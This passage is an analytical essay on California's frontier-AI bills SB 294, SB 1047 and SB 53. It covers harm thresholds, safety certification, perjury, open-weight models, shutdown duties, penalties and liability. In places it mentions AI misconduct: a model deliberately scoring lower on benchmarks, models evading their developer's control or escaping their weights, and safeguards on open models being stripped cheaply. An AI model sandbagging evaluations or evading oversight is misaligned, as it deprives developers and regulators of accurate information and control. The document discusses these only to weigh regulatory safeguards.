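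The committee answered that leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies had publicly taken such threats seriously. It cited the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their signatures make it hard to call the danger imaginary, but they are not evidence about any particular model. Wiener made a more limited claim, telling the committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might.

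The objection about present harms was separate, since someone could believe in the catastrophic risks and still raise it. Fortune (2024) reported that many people thought regulation was essential for known risks such as bias. SB 1047 did not address bias, and Wiener conceded in his release that the bill "won't address all of AI's risks and harms", but he called it an indispensable step.

That answer is partly fair, because one bill does not have to cover everything. The Legislature was considering dozens of other AI bills at the time. Semafor's *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI* described a separate proposal, endorsed by Microsoft and Workday, on automated tools for hiring and credit decisions. The answer is weaker for job losses, which Wiener had included five months earlier and then dropped from SB 1047 without a replacement.

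Some people worried about catastrophes thought the list was too broad. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argued that regulation should mostly concern disasters on the scale of 100 million deaths or an AI takeover, and that the bill's thresholds were probably too low. It proposed counting a weapons capability only if a small team could use it to kill more than a million people. The Future of Life Institute wanted the opposite change, so the $500 million figure was a compromise even among the bill's supporters.

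### The open-ended fourth item

Techdirt's *SB 1047* objected to the fourth item for a different reason, calling it a "broad catch-all provision" and arguing that developers would struggle to rule out unforeseen hazards with confidence. It is harder to design a test for a harm nobody has identified than for a known one, such as help with nerve agents.

Mowshowitz read the item more narrowly. If any $500 million of damage were enough, the drafters would not have needed to mention critical infrastructure or autonomous crime. He concluded that a comparable threat had to be similarly acute or much larger in total, so scattered medical errors would count only if they caused billions of dollars in damage. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which supports his reading. But he also recommended stating this in the bill, and a developer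 deciding whether to train an expensive model would want more certainty than a probable interpretation provides.

There was a good reason to keep the list open, since SB 294 had warned of "other unforeseen malicious uses" that a closed list would miss. The June version kept the item but changed "threats" to "grave harms". This made it slightly clearer that the harm had to be severe but added no new kind of harm.

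### The threshold in SB 53

Wiener closed the list in SB 53. The signed text, which AGORA's database of AI laws lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

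The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
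| Damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | More than $1 billion, for any of the three kinds of conduct |
| Model's contribution | Harm significantly more difficult without a covered model | Material contribution to the harm |
| Public information | No express exception | Exception if a source other than a foundation model has it in similar form |
| Comparable harms | Included | Not included |

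SB 53 settles the textbook case more clearly than SB 1047 did, and without the "ordinary person" limit. Its exception requires a source other than a foundation model, so a developer still can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. But the new definition is narrower for cyberattacks, because it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. MultiState gives the use of frontier AI to coordinate cyberattacks as an example of a catastrophic risk, but not every such attack would meet that requirement. If a skilled hacker closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, whereas SB 1047 could have covered it.

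Wiener did not bring propaganda or job losses back in SB 53. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), notes that the bill concentrates on catastrophes rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

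## What a developer had to show before training and release

SB 294 would have required frontier developers to disclose their plans and tests to a reviewing body. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its press release that companies would also explain when they would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. But the bill would not have required either the company or the state to decide whether a particular model was safe.

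SB 1047 required the developer to make that decision. Under section 22603 of the bill as introduced, a developer could certify a model as safe before training it. If it could not, it had to take a long list of precautions, test the finished model and try again to certify it. The section also prohibited a developer from training or releasing a model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. SB 294 had no such explicit stopping point.

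### The positive safety determination

Before training a covered model that is not derivative, a developer has to work out whether it can make a "positive safety determination". This is a finding that the developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model has a hazardous capability (the ability to enable one of the critical harms) or may come close to having one. The developer has to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes that others could make to the model after training.

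This standard is demanding, although "reasonably" means that the developer does not need proof. A model fails if it merely comes close to having a hazardous capability, and a developer cannot rely on having trained its model to refuse dangerous requests if an expert could undo that training.

The developer must also "incorporate all covered guidance". This includes guidance from the new state office and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the work of standard-setting bodies, industry best practices, and practices that "relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector" commonly recognise as good.

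In Hyperdimensional, Ball stressed the word "all" and questioned whether these sources would never contradict one another. Mowshowitz answered in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that the law does not work that way, and that only "applicable" standards count. He was right about NIST, the state office and the standard-setting bodies, but the part of the definition about experts, which is the vaguest, does not include the word "applicable".

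A coalition of industry groups made a similar complaint, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis. It thought nobody yet knew what would qualify as a best practice, and wanted to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener replied that he had left the definition open on purpose because the field would keep changing. The committee still found the language "arguably overly vague".

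### Comparison with a weaker or safer model

A developer can avoid most of this analysis by forecasting that its model will score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already certified, a shortcut Mowshowitz had stressed in his reply to Ball. The developer can also compare its model with one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities."

The rule relies on the thing developers are best at forecasting. Ball accepted that they can predict scores on broad benchmarks with reasonable certainty before training, though he thought they could not predict every specific ability. Mowshowitz still listed four ways in which the comparison could fail:

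- A developer might hold its own scores down, for instance by leaving relevant material out of the training data. Or an earlier developer might have inflated its scores, so that an honest competitor scores lower without being weaker.
- The model might understand its situation and choose to score lower.
- The forecast might be wrong.
- The benchmarks might not measure what matters.

The last problem can arise without any cheating. The developer of a biology model above the compute threshold could claim the shortcut because the model scored below an ordinary chatbot on general-purpose benchmarks, even if it was much more useful than the chatbot to someone designing a pathogen. The bill's clause against unreasonable determinations might defeat the claim, but somebody would first have to notice the problem.

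Determinations could also form a chain. One company certifies its model, a second certifies a weaker model by comparing it with the first, and a third certifies a still weaker model by comparing it with the second. The bill does not require the later companies to check the earlier work, so an error in the first determination could carry over to the later ones.

### Certification under penalty of perjury

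A developer that makes the determination before training must send the state a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its conclusion. Ball argued that whoever signed it would be guilty of a felony if the model turned out to be unsafe. In his rebuttal to Mowshowitz in Hyperdimensional, he put the risk at four years in jail. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the industry coalition, also warned of "potentially criminal liability" (CalChamber 2024).

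Ball's description of the law was mostly wrong. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a perjury conviction in California requires proof that a person willfully stated something they knew to be false. Wiener told later critics that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury", and Calvin, the co-sponsor's lawyer, told 80,000 Hours that perjury means intentional lying. In the same rebuttal, Ball himself asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be knowingly false, but said he would read the bill as written. But the bill uses the word "perjury", which already meant a willful and knowing falsehood in California law.

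An executive who honestly believed the certificate would therefore have had a good defence. One who knew about a worrying test result on a smaller model and left it out would have been at greater risk, because the certificate had to state the basis for the finding. Brookings also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the provision, and even a failed prosecution is unpleasant for the accused. Companies would probably have hesitated to certify a model they had not yet trained, and the drafters may not have minded that effect.

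Section 22603 of the bill expressly applied the penalty of perjury only to the determination made before training, when a company was forecasting its model's safety, and not to what a company reported after testing the finished model. The official digest, however, mentions perjury just after the annual certificates that developers of riskier models had to file. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested making the certification process consistent. Wiener eventually replaced the perjury provision with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government.

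### Training without a determination

A developer that can't make the determination may still train its model but must take precautions first. It must protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, and prevent accidental release or escape of its weights. SB 1047 keeps SB 294's reference to advanced persistent threats but requires only protections that are "appropriate in light of the risks", so a developer would not have to guarantee that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The developer must also follow all covered guidance and be able to shut the model down promptly.

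The most important precaution is a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the model's risks throughout its life. It has to give "reasonable assurance" of one of two results. Either the developer will not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or enable anyone else to make such a derivative, or its safeguards will be good enough to prevent critical harms. The protocol must:

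- name the tests, and the results, that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability;
- explain how the tests allow for outside experts who fine-tune or modify the model to bring out dangerous abilities;
- give enough detail for other people to repeat the tests and check whether the developer has followed the plan;
- describe the conditions that would require a full shutdown;
- set out how the developer can change the protocol.

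The protocol resembles a responsible scaling policy of the kind METR had described, but it has legal force. The developer chooses its own tests and limits before it knows whether they will be inconvenient. It must review the protocol every year and can revise it, as long as the new version still gives reasonable assurance and the state receives it within ten business days.

Senior staff had to make sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol, and the developer had to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists "third-party model testing" among the bill's requirements. This overstates the bill, which only required developers to make their tests repeatable and let them decide when an outside auditor was appropriate. The Future of Life Institute objected that "Big Tech companies should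 not be grading their own homework". The Senate Judiciary Committee thought independent audits might be critical, and the final version of SB 1047 required an outside auditor.

Even with all this in place, the developer must not start training if there is still an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

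### Testing and release

When training ends, the developer has to test the model as its protocol describes. If the results are good enough, the developer can make the positive safety determination at this point, and most of the precautions lapse. It then sends the state a certificate with its methods and results.

The deadline for this certificate is confusing. The developer must file "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the model's commercial or public release, but the text does not specify when the 90 days begin. If they run from the determination, a developer that made it on 1 March and released the model on 10 March would have until 9 April, so the state could receive the test results a month after the release.

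If the developer still cannot rule out a hazardous capability, it may release the model, but it must have reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model or its derivatives to cause a critical harm. It must also be able, as far as reasonably possible, to trace harmful actions to the model and the user responsible, and it must set reasonable requirements for anyone who builds on the model. It must not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains that an individual could use it to cause a critical harm.

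Mowshowitz was surprised that the bill let a developer release a model it had failed to show was safe, and asked in his notes, "you can still deploy it at all?!" Such a model would also be more capable than any already certified. He could not see what safeguards would make its release acceptable, and worried that the drafters had not taken such cases seriously.

The wording partly supports him. The rule against training covers harm caused by "the covered model itself", but the rule against release mentions only harm caused by "an individual". If a developer discovered after training that its model might cause a catastrophe on its own, the ban on release would not clearly apply. The developer's protocol might still stop the release, so this is probably a drafting oversight.

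The developer of a model without a determination must certify every year that it is complying with the law. The chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign the certificate, which must describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol will not be enough.

### Incident reports

Any developer of a covered model must report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as quickly as possible, and at most 72 hours after learning of it or having good reason to believe it happened. This applies even if the developer has certified the model as safe. There are four kinds of incident:

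- the model behaves unsafely on its own for a sustained period, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights leak or escape;
- the controls that limit access to a hazardous capability suffer a critical failure;
- someone uses a hazardous capability without authorisation.

Mowshowitz found the exception for users' requests strange, since a model that behaves dangerously whenever a user asks is also a safety problem. The last item would catch the worst of these cases, but only if the model has a hazardous capability. "Malicious use" of the weights, however, has no minimum level of harm. If someone downloaded a covered model and used it to write fraudulent emails, the developer might have had to report it within 72 hours of finding out.

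### One developer on both routes

Imagine a company, Alder, that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the bill's threshold. At the chip prices used earlier for a run at the threshold, training it would cost about $280 million.

Suppose first that a competitor has already certified a stronger model. Alder trains several small models and uses them to forecast that its large model will score below the competitor's on every relevant benchmark. An executive signs the certificate under penalty of perjury, and training begins. Alder does not need a safety and security protocol or the ability to shut the model down. When the model is finished, section 22603 does not require Alder to test whether its forecast was right. Alder only has to re-evaluate its safeguards periodically and report incidents.

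Now suppose Alder's model is likely to be the best in the world. Alder has no stronger model to compare it with, and cannot tell from its small models what the large one will be able to do. Alder therefore secures its computers, writes a protocol and sends it to the state. It decides that any remaining risk is reasonable and trains the model. Biologists and security experts then spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, fine-tuning some copies for the purpose.

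If they find nothing close to a hazardous capability, Alder can certify the model and release it much like any other product. If they find that the model can plan a severe attack on a power grid, Alder can still sell access through its own servers, as long as filters, monitoring and checks on users reduce the risk enough. Alder would then file a certificate every year.

| Stage | Certified before training | Certified after testing | Not certified |
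|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Security, shutdown capability and protocol | Security, shutdown capability and protocol |
| After training | No test expressly required | Tests, then a certificate with the results | Tests |
| Before release | No further safeguards | No further safeguards | Reasonable safeguards, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains |
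| Every year | No certificate | No certificate | Certificate from a senior executive |
| After an incident | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |

Calvin, who supported the bill, later estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, which for Alder would be between about $3 million and $25 million. His estimate was for the amended bill of August 2024, so it is only a rough guide to the February version.

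### Ruling out a capability before training

The industry coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they would have to train a model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until they had shown that it was safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill. A developer had to determine *whether* it could make a positive safety determination, and if it could not, it could still train the model with precautions. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to make a positive determination before training.

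The committee was right that the bill did not ban training. But its answer means that the determination before training would have been of little use for the most advanced models, which were the reason for the bill. Wiener supported this conclusion when he told the committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, but that performance on individual tasks is harder to predict, and that "without testing it is impossible to rule out" hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. Ball had made almost the same point in February, writing that models frequently show "emergent capabilities" during training.

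Ball and Mowshowitz agreed that a developer probably could not know in advance whether a model worth training was safe, and mainly disagreed about what followed from this. Mowshowitz saw the early determination as an "escape clause" for developers of weaker models, while everyone else could wait until training was over. Ball replied that anyone without a determination had to meet many time-consuming requirements before training, and that Mowshowitz was "unambiguously wrong" to overlook them. The requirements did apply before training, as Ball said, but a developer could usually meet them and train its model anyway, as Mowshowitz said.

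In the May 2024 episode of Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz described three stages: a theoretical reason to think the model safe, then tests, then safeguards. Calvin called this a good summary. Labenz added that a theoretical reason would probably take a conceptual breakthrough that nobody seemed to be counting on. The early determination could therefore become more widely usable if the science improved, but in 2024 it was realistic mainly for models behind the frontier.

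Ball also gave an example to argue that the standard was hopeless even for a finished model. He asked GPT-4, in broken English, to write an email telling the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email, which a hacker could have used to steal those passwords. Ball asked how a developer could rule out this kind of misuse. The example is weak under the bill's test, because people write convincing phishing emails without a covered model. But a dangerous request can look innocent, as this one did, and that makes safeguards harder to design.

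Developers can test a finished model. The committee quoted Sam Altman's testimony that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. But tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. Brookings notes that it is difficult to bring out everything a frontier model can do, and that best practices for doing so were still developing. The word "reasonably" allowed a developer to certify a model despite this uncertainty, though nobody could know how much uncertainty a court would accept.

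The larger weakness is that a company like Alder could certify a model based on a forecast and never have to test it. By March 2024 Wiener had added a clause for good-faith errors, under which a developer would count as compliant if it reported its mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The clause was sensible, but it helped only developers that tested their models promptly, which the bill still did not expressly require.

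### Open models

The requirements were much harder to meet for a developer that published its model's weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can block dangerous requests, suspend users and correct mistakes, but a developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. Ball concluded that the rules for releasing a model without a determination made it "impossible to open source".

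His first article went further, claiming that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". In his rebuttal to Mowshowitz, he conceded that he should have referred to new open-source *foundation* models.

Ball's corrected claim is still slightly too broad. A model with a positive safety determination would have been free of the main restrictions, and its developer could have published it. The test was the same for open and closed models, because developers always had to assume that experts might modify the model. The bill became a serious obstacle only if the developer could not rule out a hazardous capability.

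In that case, it is hard to see how the developer could have published the weights lawfully. It would have had to prevent people from misusing the model or using it to make a harmful derivative. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Labenz mentioned research in which even harmless fine-tuning, on chat data without refusals, accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A developer could write requirements into its licence, but a terrorist would ignore them.

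The bill's supporters found this result acceptable. Calvin gave 80,000 Hours the example of a future "Llama 7" that Meta finds in testing can easily attack critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse, but someone removes that protection for a small amount of money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to deny all responsibility for something so foreseeable. He was defending the later standard of reasonable care, but his argument also applies to the introduced bill. Mowshowitz wrote that critics were in effect admitting that open models were unsafe and that nothing could fix them.

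That is unfair to the critics, because a model can be harmless even if its developer cannot show it. Under SB 1047, a closed developer with doubtful test results could have added safeguards and released its model, while an open developer with the same results would have had to keep the weights private. Uncertainty would therefore have restricted open developers more. Whether this is a fault depends on how one weighs the benefits of open models against the danger of an irreversible release. Wiener said he valued open models and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without putting an undue burden on everyone downstream.

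CalChamber also objected to incident reporting, which it called incompatible with open source because a developer would have to monitor "all downstream uses and applications". But the clause does not expressly require developers to look for incidents. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns of an incident, or learns enough to believe one has occurred. The developer of a popular open model might still have received many complaints about misuse, with three days to decide whether each one was reportable.

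### Shutting down copies

The shutdown requirement had a similar problem. The bill defines "full shutdown" as stopping a covered model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented computers. The definition does not specify which person. If "a person" means anyone, a developer would have to be able to switch off every copy in the world, which is impossible for published weights. If it means the developer, the developer would not have to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers.

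Mowshowitz read the requirement as covering only computers the developer controls, and he objected to that limit. He argued that the point of a shutdown in a real emergency is to stop the model everywhere, whether or not the developer controls the computer. His reading is the more natural one, and it limits the requirement's purpose. A developer could stop a misbehaving model on servers the developer owned or rented, but could not stop a published or stolen copy.

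The wording was disputed for months. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, later claimed that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. Calvin called this false, because by then the bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. Brookings is more cautious, noting that an amendment of 20 June limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer", including unmodified copies, but still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener fixed this only in the final amendments. Brookings also states that earlier versions had "unambiguously" required control by the developer, but this is an overstatement for the introduced text, which referred to "a person".

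### Risks that only a competitor knows about

Under the last part of section 22603, a developer that relies on an unreasonable determination still has all its other duties. A determination is unreasonable if the developer failed to consider a reasonably foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, and reached the wrong answer as a result. A risk counts as foreseeable if a government body such as the federal AI Safety Institute, or "any other developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model", has identified it by the time the developer releases its model.

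A competitor's discovery can make a risk foreseeable even if the competitor never publishes it. Suppose a developer, Alder, certifies its model in March and starts training. In June, a competitor finds a way of prompting such models that makes them much better at designing weapons, and it tells nobody. Alder releases its model in August, and the same method works on it. The competitor's discovery makes the risk foreseeable, so Alder's determination was unreasonable, and Alder should have taken all the precautions before training. Alder could not have known this in March, when nobody had made the discovery, or in August, when only the competitor knew about it.

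One reason for a strict rule is that a company should not be able to defend itself by saying it never looked for a danger that its competitors had found. The rule might also encourage developers to share their findings. Its effect is limited because it applies only when the determination was wrong, and making an unreasonable determination is not perjury.

As drafted, though, the rule is unfair. A developer can read published research and ask its competitors what they have found, but cannot make them answer. Limiting the clause to risks that someone had published or reported to the state would have kept most of the benefit. Mowshowitz mentioned the clause in his summary of the bill without objecting to it, and Ball did not discuss it in either February article. The drafters do not seem to have defended it publicly. The good-faith clause Wiener added in March would not have helped Alder, because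 it did not protect unreasonable determinations.

### The return to disclosure

Wiener later replaced the positive safety determination, and the final version mainly required developers to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety and security protocol. Newsom vetoed that version and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53, which followed from the group's recommendations, requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols publicly and report the most critical incidents, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. This is much closer to SB 294, although SB 294 did not mention publishing the plans.

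## Penalties, lawsuits and a new state office

SB 294, in the text preserved by LegiPlex, proposed liability for anyone who failed to take "appropriate precautions" with a frontier model. It also mentioned a reviewing body that could audit developers. Wiener's SB 1047 made California's Attorney General responsible for enforcement and created a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance and read developers' reports, but gave it no power to audit.

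### When the Attorney General could sue

Section 22606 of the bill, as the California Legislature printed it in February 2024, requires an Attorney General who has "reasonable cause to believe that a person is violating this chapter" to start a civil case. Such a case can lead to payments and court orders but not prison. Reasonable cause is a low bar for starting a case, and the Attorney General would still have to prove the violation to win.

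The bill uses the word "shall", which normally leaves no choice, so read literally it would have forced the Attorney General to sue over a certificate that arrived a week late. The word might have had little effect in practice, because prosecutors usually choose their own cases and judges rarely order them to bring one. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote only that the Attorney General "can" hold a developer accountable.

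A court could order a developer to stop what it was doing or to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The provision used "harm" rather than the defined term "critical harm", so a much smaller injury than a $500 million cyberattack might have been enough.

The limit applies only to that paragraph. The next paragraph lets a court grant other relief, including damages for "persons aggrieved" and a full shutdown of the model, without mentioning harm or risk. So if a developer never wrote a safety and security protocol but its model had hurt nobody, a court could have ordered the model shut down but not deleted. This seems more likely to be a drafting slip than a deliberate choice, because a long shutdown would cost a developer almost as much as deletion, though there is some logic in the difference, since a developer can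 restart a model after a shutdown. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from that April described damages and shutdown orders, like deletion, as available only after harm or an imminent threat.

Civil penalties had no such limit in the February text either. Wiener's press release describes the Attorney General stepping in when a developer causes severe harm by behaving irresponsibly, or when its negligence poses an imminent threat, but the bill would also have let the Attorney General seek a penalty for missing paperwork.

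### Penalties for a $100 million model

The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. Labour costs did not count. For a model that cost $100 million without labour, the sums are:

- first violation: 10% × $100 million = $10 million
- later violation: 30% × $100 million = $30 million

If the $100 million included $30 million of salaries, the limits would fall to $7 million and $21 million. For Alder, the imaginary company with a $280 million training run, the limits would be at least $28 million and $84 million. They could be higher because the bill refers to the cost of developing a model, which may include failed experiments and data as well as the final run.

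The bill does not explain how to count violations, so a developer could not have been sure of its maximum penalty. Suppose a developer of a $100 million model neglects five duties at once. If a court treats this as a single first violation, the maximum is $10 million. If it treats one failure as the first violation and the other four as subsequent, the maximum is $10 million + 4 × $30 million = $130 million, more than the model cost. The more natural reading is that a "subsequent" violation happens after an earlier one.

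On the lower count, the penalty is a fairly weak deterrent. Calvin put the cost of complying with the August version at a single-digit percentage of training costs. At 5 percent, compliance would cost $5 million for a $100 million model. A developer that saw a one in three chance of getting caught would expect to pay about $3.3 million for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money might have skipped the safety work. The threat of a shutdown would probably have worried it more.

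The penalty formula fits cloud companies badly. The bill also gave them duties, and a court could penalise them for violations, but a cloud company that fails to check a customer has not developed a model. The penalty might depend on what the customer spent, which the cloud company may not know. If the customer never trained a model, it is unclear what the 10 percent would apply to.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wanted a tougher bill. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argued that penalties should depend on a model's risk, which may have little to do with its training cost. His objection is reasonable, since a $60 million biology model could be more dangerous than a $500 million chatbot, yet its developer would face a maximum first penalty of $6 million, compared with $50 million for the chatbot's developer. However, training costs are easy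 to calculate, as Weil conceded. A court can work them out from invoices, whereas it would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that had not happened.

Defendants in the same case would be jointly and severally liable for penalties, so the state could collect the whole amount from any of them. If two companies broke the law together and one went bankrupt, the other would have to pay everything.

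The drafters also expected companies to hide behind subsidiaries. Alder, for example, might set up a company with no assets, Alder Training, to develop its model while the parent company kept the money from selling access. A court would have to disregard the separation and hold both companies liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" taken steps to limit or avoid liability, and if the structure made it harder to collect penalties or enforce an order. The provision would not apply if Alder had created the subsidiary years earlier for tax reasons. The state would then have to rely on the ordinary rules about sham companies, which are harder to satisfy.

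### Lawsuits by injured people

SB 1047 did not expressly allow injured people to sue under the act. A lawyers' summary on JD Supra called the Attorney General's authority "exclusive". The introduced text does not contain that word, but California courts generally let private people sue under a statute only when the Legislature has shown that it meant them to. The Attorney General could ask a court to award damages to victims, but the victims would have had no control over whether the state sued or settled.

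They could still have sued under other law, because Section 8 of the bill provides that its duties add to those in existing law. The most important existing rule is negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that people in California are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The committee was analysing a later bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously, and it knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. Air Canada had made a similar argument after its chatbot misled a passenger about a discount. It called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

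Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI industry wrongly believed that existing negligence law did not apply to them. Some developers of open models pointed to the disclaimers in their licences. Calvin replied that a licence binds only the developer and the person who accepts it, so it cannot take away the rights of anyone else the model harms. He thought SB 1047 would serve partly as a reminder of responsibilities companies already had.

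A negligence case against an AI developer would be difficult, because the victim has to show what a careful developer would have done. The bill offered some help with this. It told the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, which judges use to explain the law to jurors, for cases brought by people whom a model's hazardous capability had injured. The Division had to consider:

- how rigorous and detailed the developer's safety and security protocol was;
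- how it compared with the protocols of similar developers;
- the quality of its safeguards and tests for the capability that caused the injury;
- whether the developer followed it, and whether following it fully might have prevented the harm;
- how carefully the developer had investigated, measured and documented the model's risks.

These factors could help either side. A victim could point to a promise in the protocol that the developer had broken, while a developer that had faithfully followed a thorough protocol could use it to show that it had been careful. The comparison with other developers is the weakest factor, because a poor protocol looks acceptable if everyone else's is just as poor. The Division could only propose the instructions, and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, would decide whether to adopt them.

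SB 294 included a more ambitious idea: sharing liability between malicious users and careless suppliers. SB 1047 has no rule for dividing liability this way. Suppose a hacker with no money uses a model to do $600 million of damage to a power company. If the developer had broken its duties under the act, the Attorney General could sue it and seek damages for the power company. If the developer had complied with every duty, it would owe nothing under the act. Either way, the power company could sue for negligence, and the court would divide responsibility under California's ordinary rules.

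In his later Pirate Wires article, Ball objected that the bill made developers liable for major crimes by third parties "beyond the developers' direct control". He left out that the bill made a developer liable only if it had broken one of its own duties. But one of those duties was to have reasonable safeguards against misuse, so after a serious crime a court would look closely at whatever the developer had failed to prevent.

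Weil thought the bill was too lenient because nobody knew how to make frontier models reliably safe. In his view, a developer could follow every accepted practice and still cause a disaster, and the state would struggle to prove that it had done anything wrong. He wanted strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had not been careless. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. When critics objected that this would slow innovation, Weil replied that a model worth building should earn more than the cost of the damage it causes.

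Weil recognised that strict liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns. Once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt the company, the threat of further damages doesn't make it more careful. He proposed compulsory insurance, plus punitive damages after smaller incidents, scaled to the disaster that might have happened. According to Weil, punitive damages were added to the bill in the Judiciary Committee, but without guidance on when to award them or how large they should be. Wiener rejected strict liability, which made the bill easier to defend but left the public with most of the risk of an unforeseen disaster.

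### The Frontier Model Division

The Division would have been part of the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's own computer systems. Its greatest power would have been to issue guidance, standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. Developers that could not certify their models as safe would have been required to implement any applicable guidance, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria the Division set.

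The Division would also set up a system for accrediting outside auditors for three years at a time. These auditors could certify that a developer was following the Division's standards, but no developer would have to hire one.

The Division had to review the annual certificates from developers that had not shown their models to be safe, and publish a summary of its findings. The bill did not expressly require it to review certificates from developers that claimed their models were safe, although an error in one of those could release a developer from most of the act. The Division could presumably have read them anyway, because it could advise the Attorney General about possible violations.

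The office would publish developers' incident reports without names, though so few developers would be covered that readers could probably guess who was involved. It would also run confidential meetings where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law.

The Division would also describe the kinds of AI incident likely to justify a state of emergency and the orders a governor might then give. It would appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to declare one. These provisions did not reduce the governor's own powers. SB 294 had contained no similar provisions.

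Another committee, on open-source AI, would write evaluation guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities and study incentives, such as tax credits, for open models outside the bill's scope. It would also advise on future policy, the only one of its tasks that might help developers worried about publishing a covered model. This role is more modest than the one Wiener's office described, a council to "advocate for and support" open-source development.

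Developers would pay for the Division through fees, including one for submitting a certificate. In Hyperdimensional, Ball predicted that the Division's experts would be expensive and that the fees might become "a kind of implicit tax on AI activity". The bill limited the fees to the reasonable costs of running the Division, and the Legislature had to approve the spending. If the Division cost $6 million a year and four developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1.5 million, or about half a percent of what Alder spent on training. That would be a small tax, though each developer would pay more if the Division were larger and had fewer developers to charge.

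Unlike the reviewing body in SB 294, the Division could not audit developers. It also could not order new tests or block a release. The Future of Life Institute asked Wiener either to let the Division audit developers or to require audits by accredited third parties. The committee suggested giving both the Division and the Attorney General a stronger role, and thought the Division would need more resources.

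### Vague standards from an unelected office

Ball complained that the bill amounted to "appointing unelected bureaucrats to set nebulous AI safety 'guidelines'". From the New World's newsletter post *Block SB 1047* claimed that these officials could "direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will". The claim about criminal liability is wrong. The only crime in the bill was perjury, and the Division could not prosecute anyone or impose penalties. The elected Attorney General would decide whether to sue, and a judge would decide whether the developer had broken the law.

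The complaint about standards is more serious. The bill gave the Division a broad goal and let it write the detailed rules that developers would have to follow. Wiener defended this openness by arguing that the field would keep changing. That is the usual reason for giving such work to an agency, and it is a good one here, since a legislature that meets for part of the year cannot easily keep up with new ways of testing models. The Division probably could not have changed its rules at will, because California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, and the bill did not exempt the Division from that procedure.

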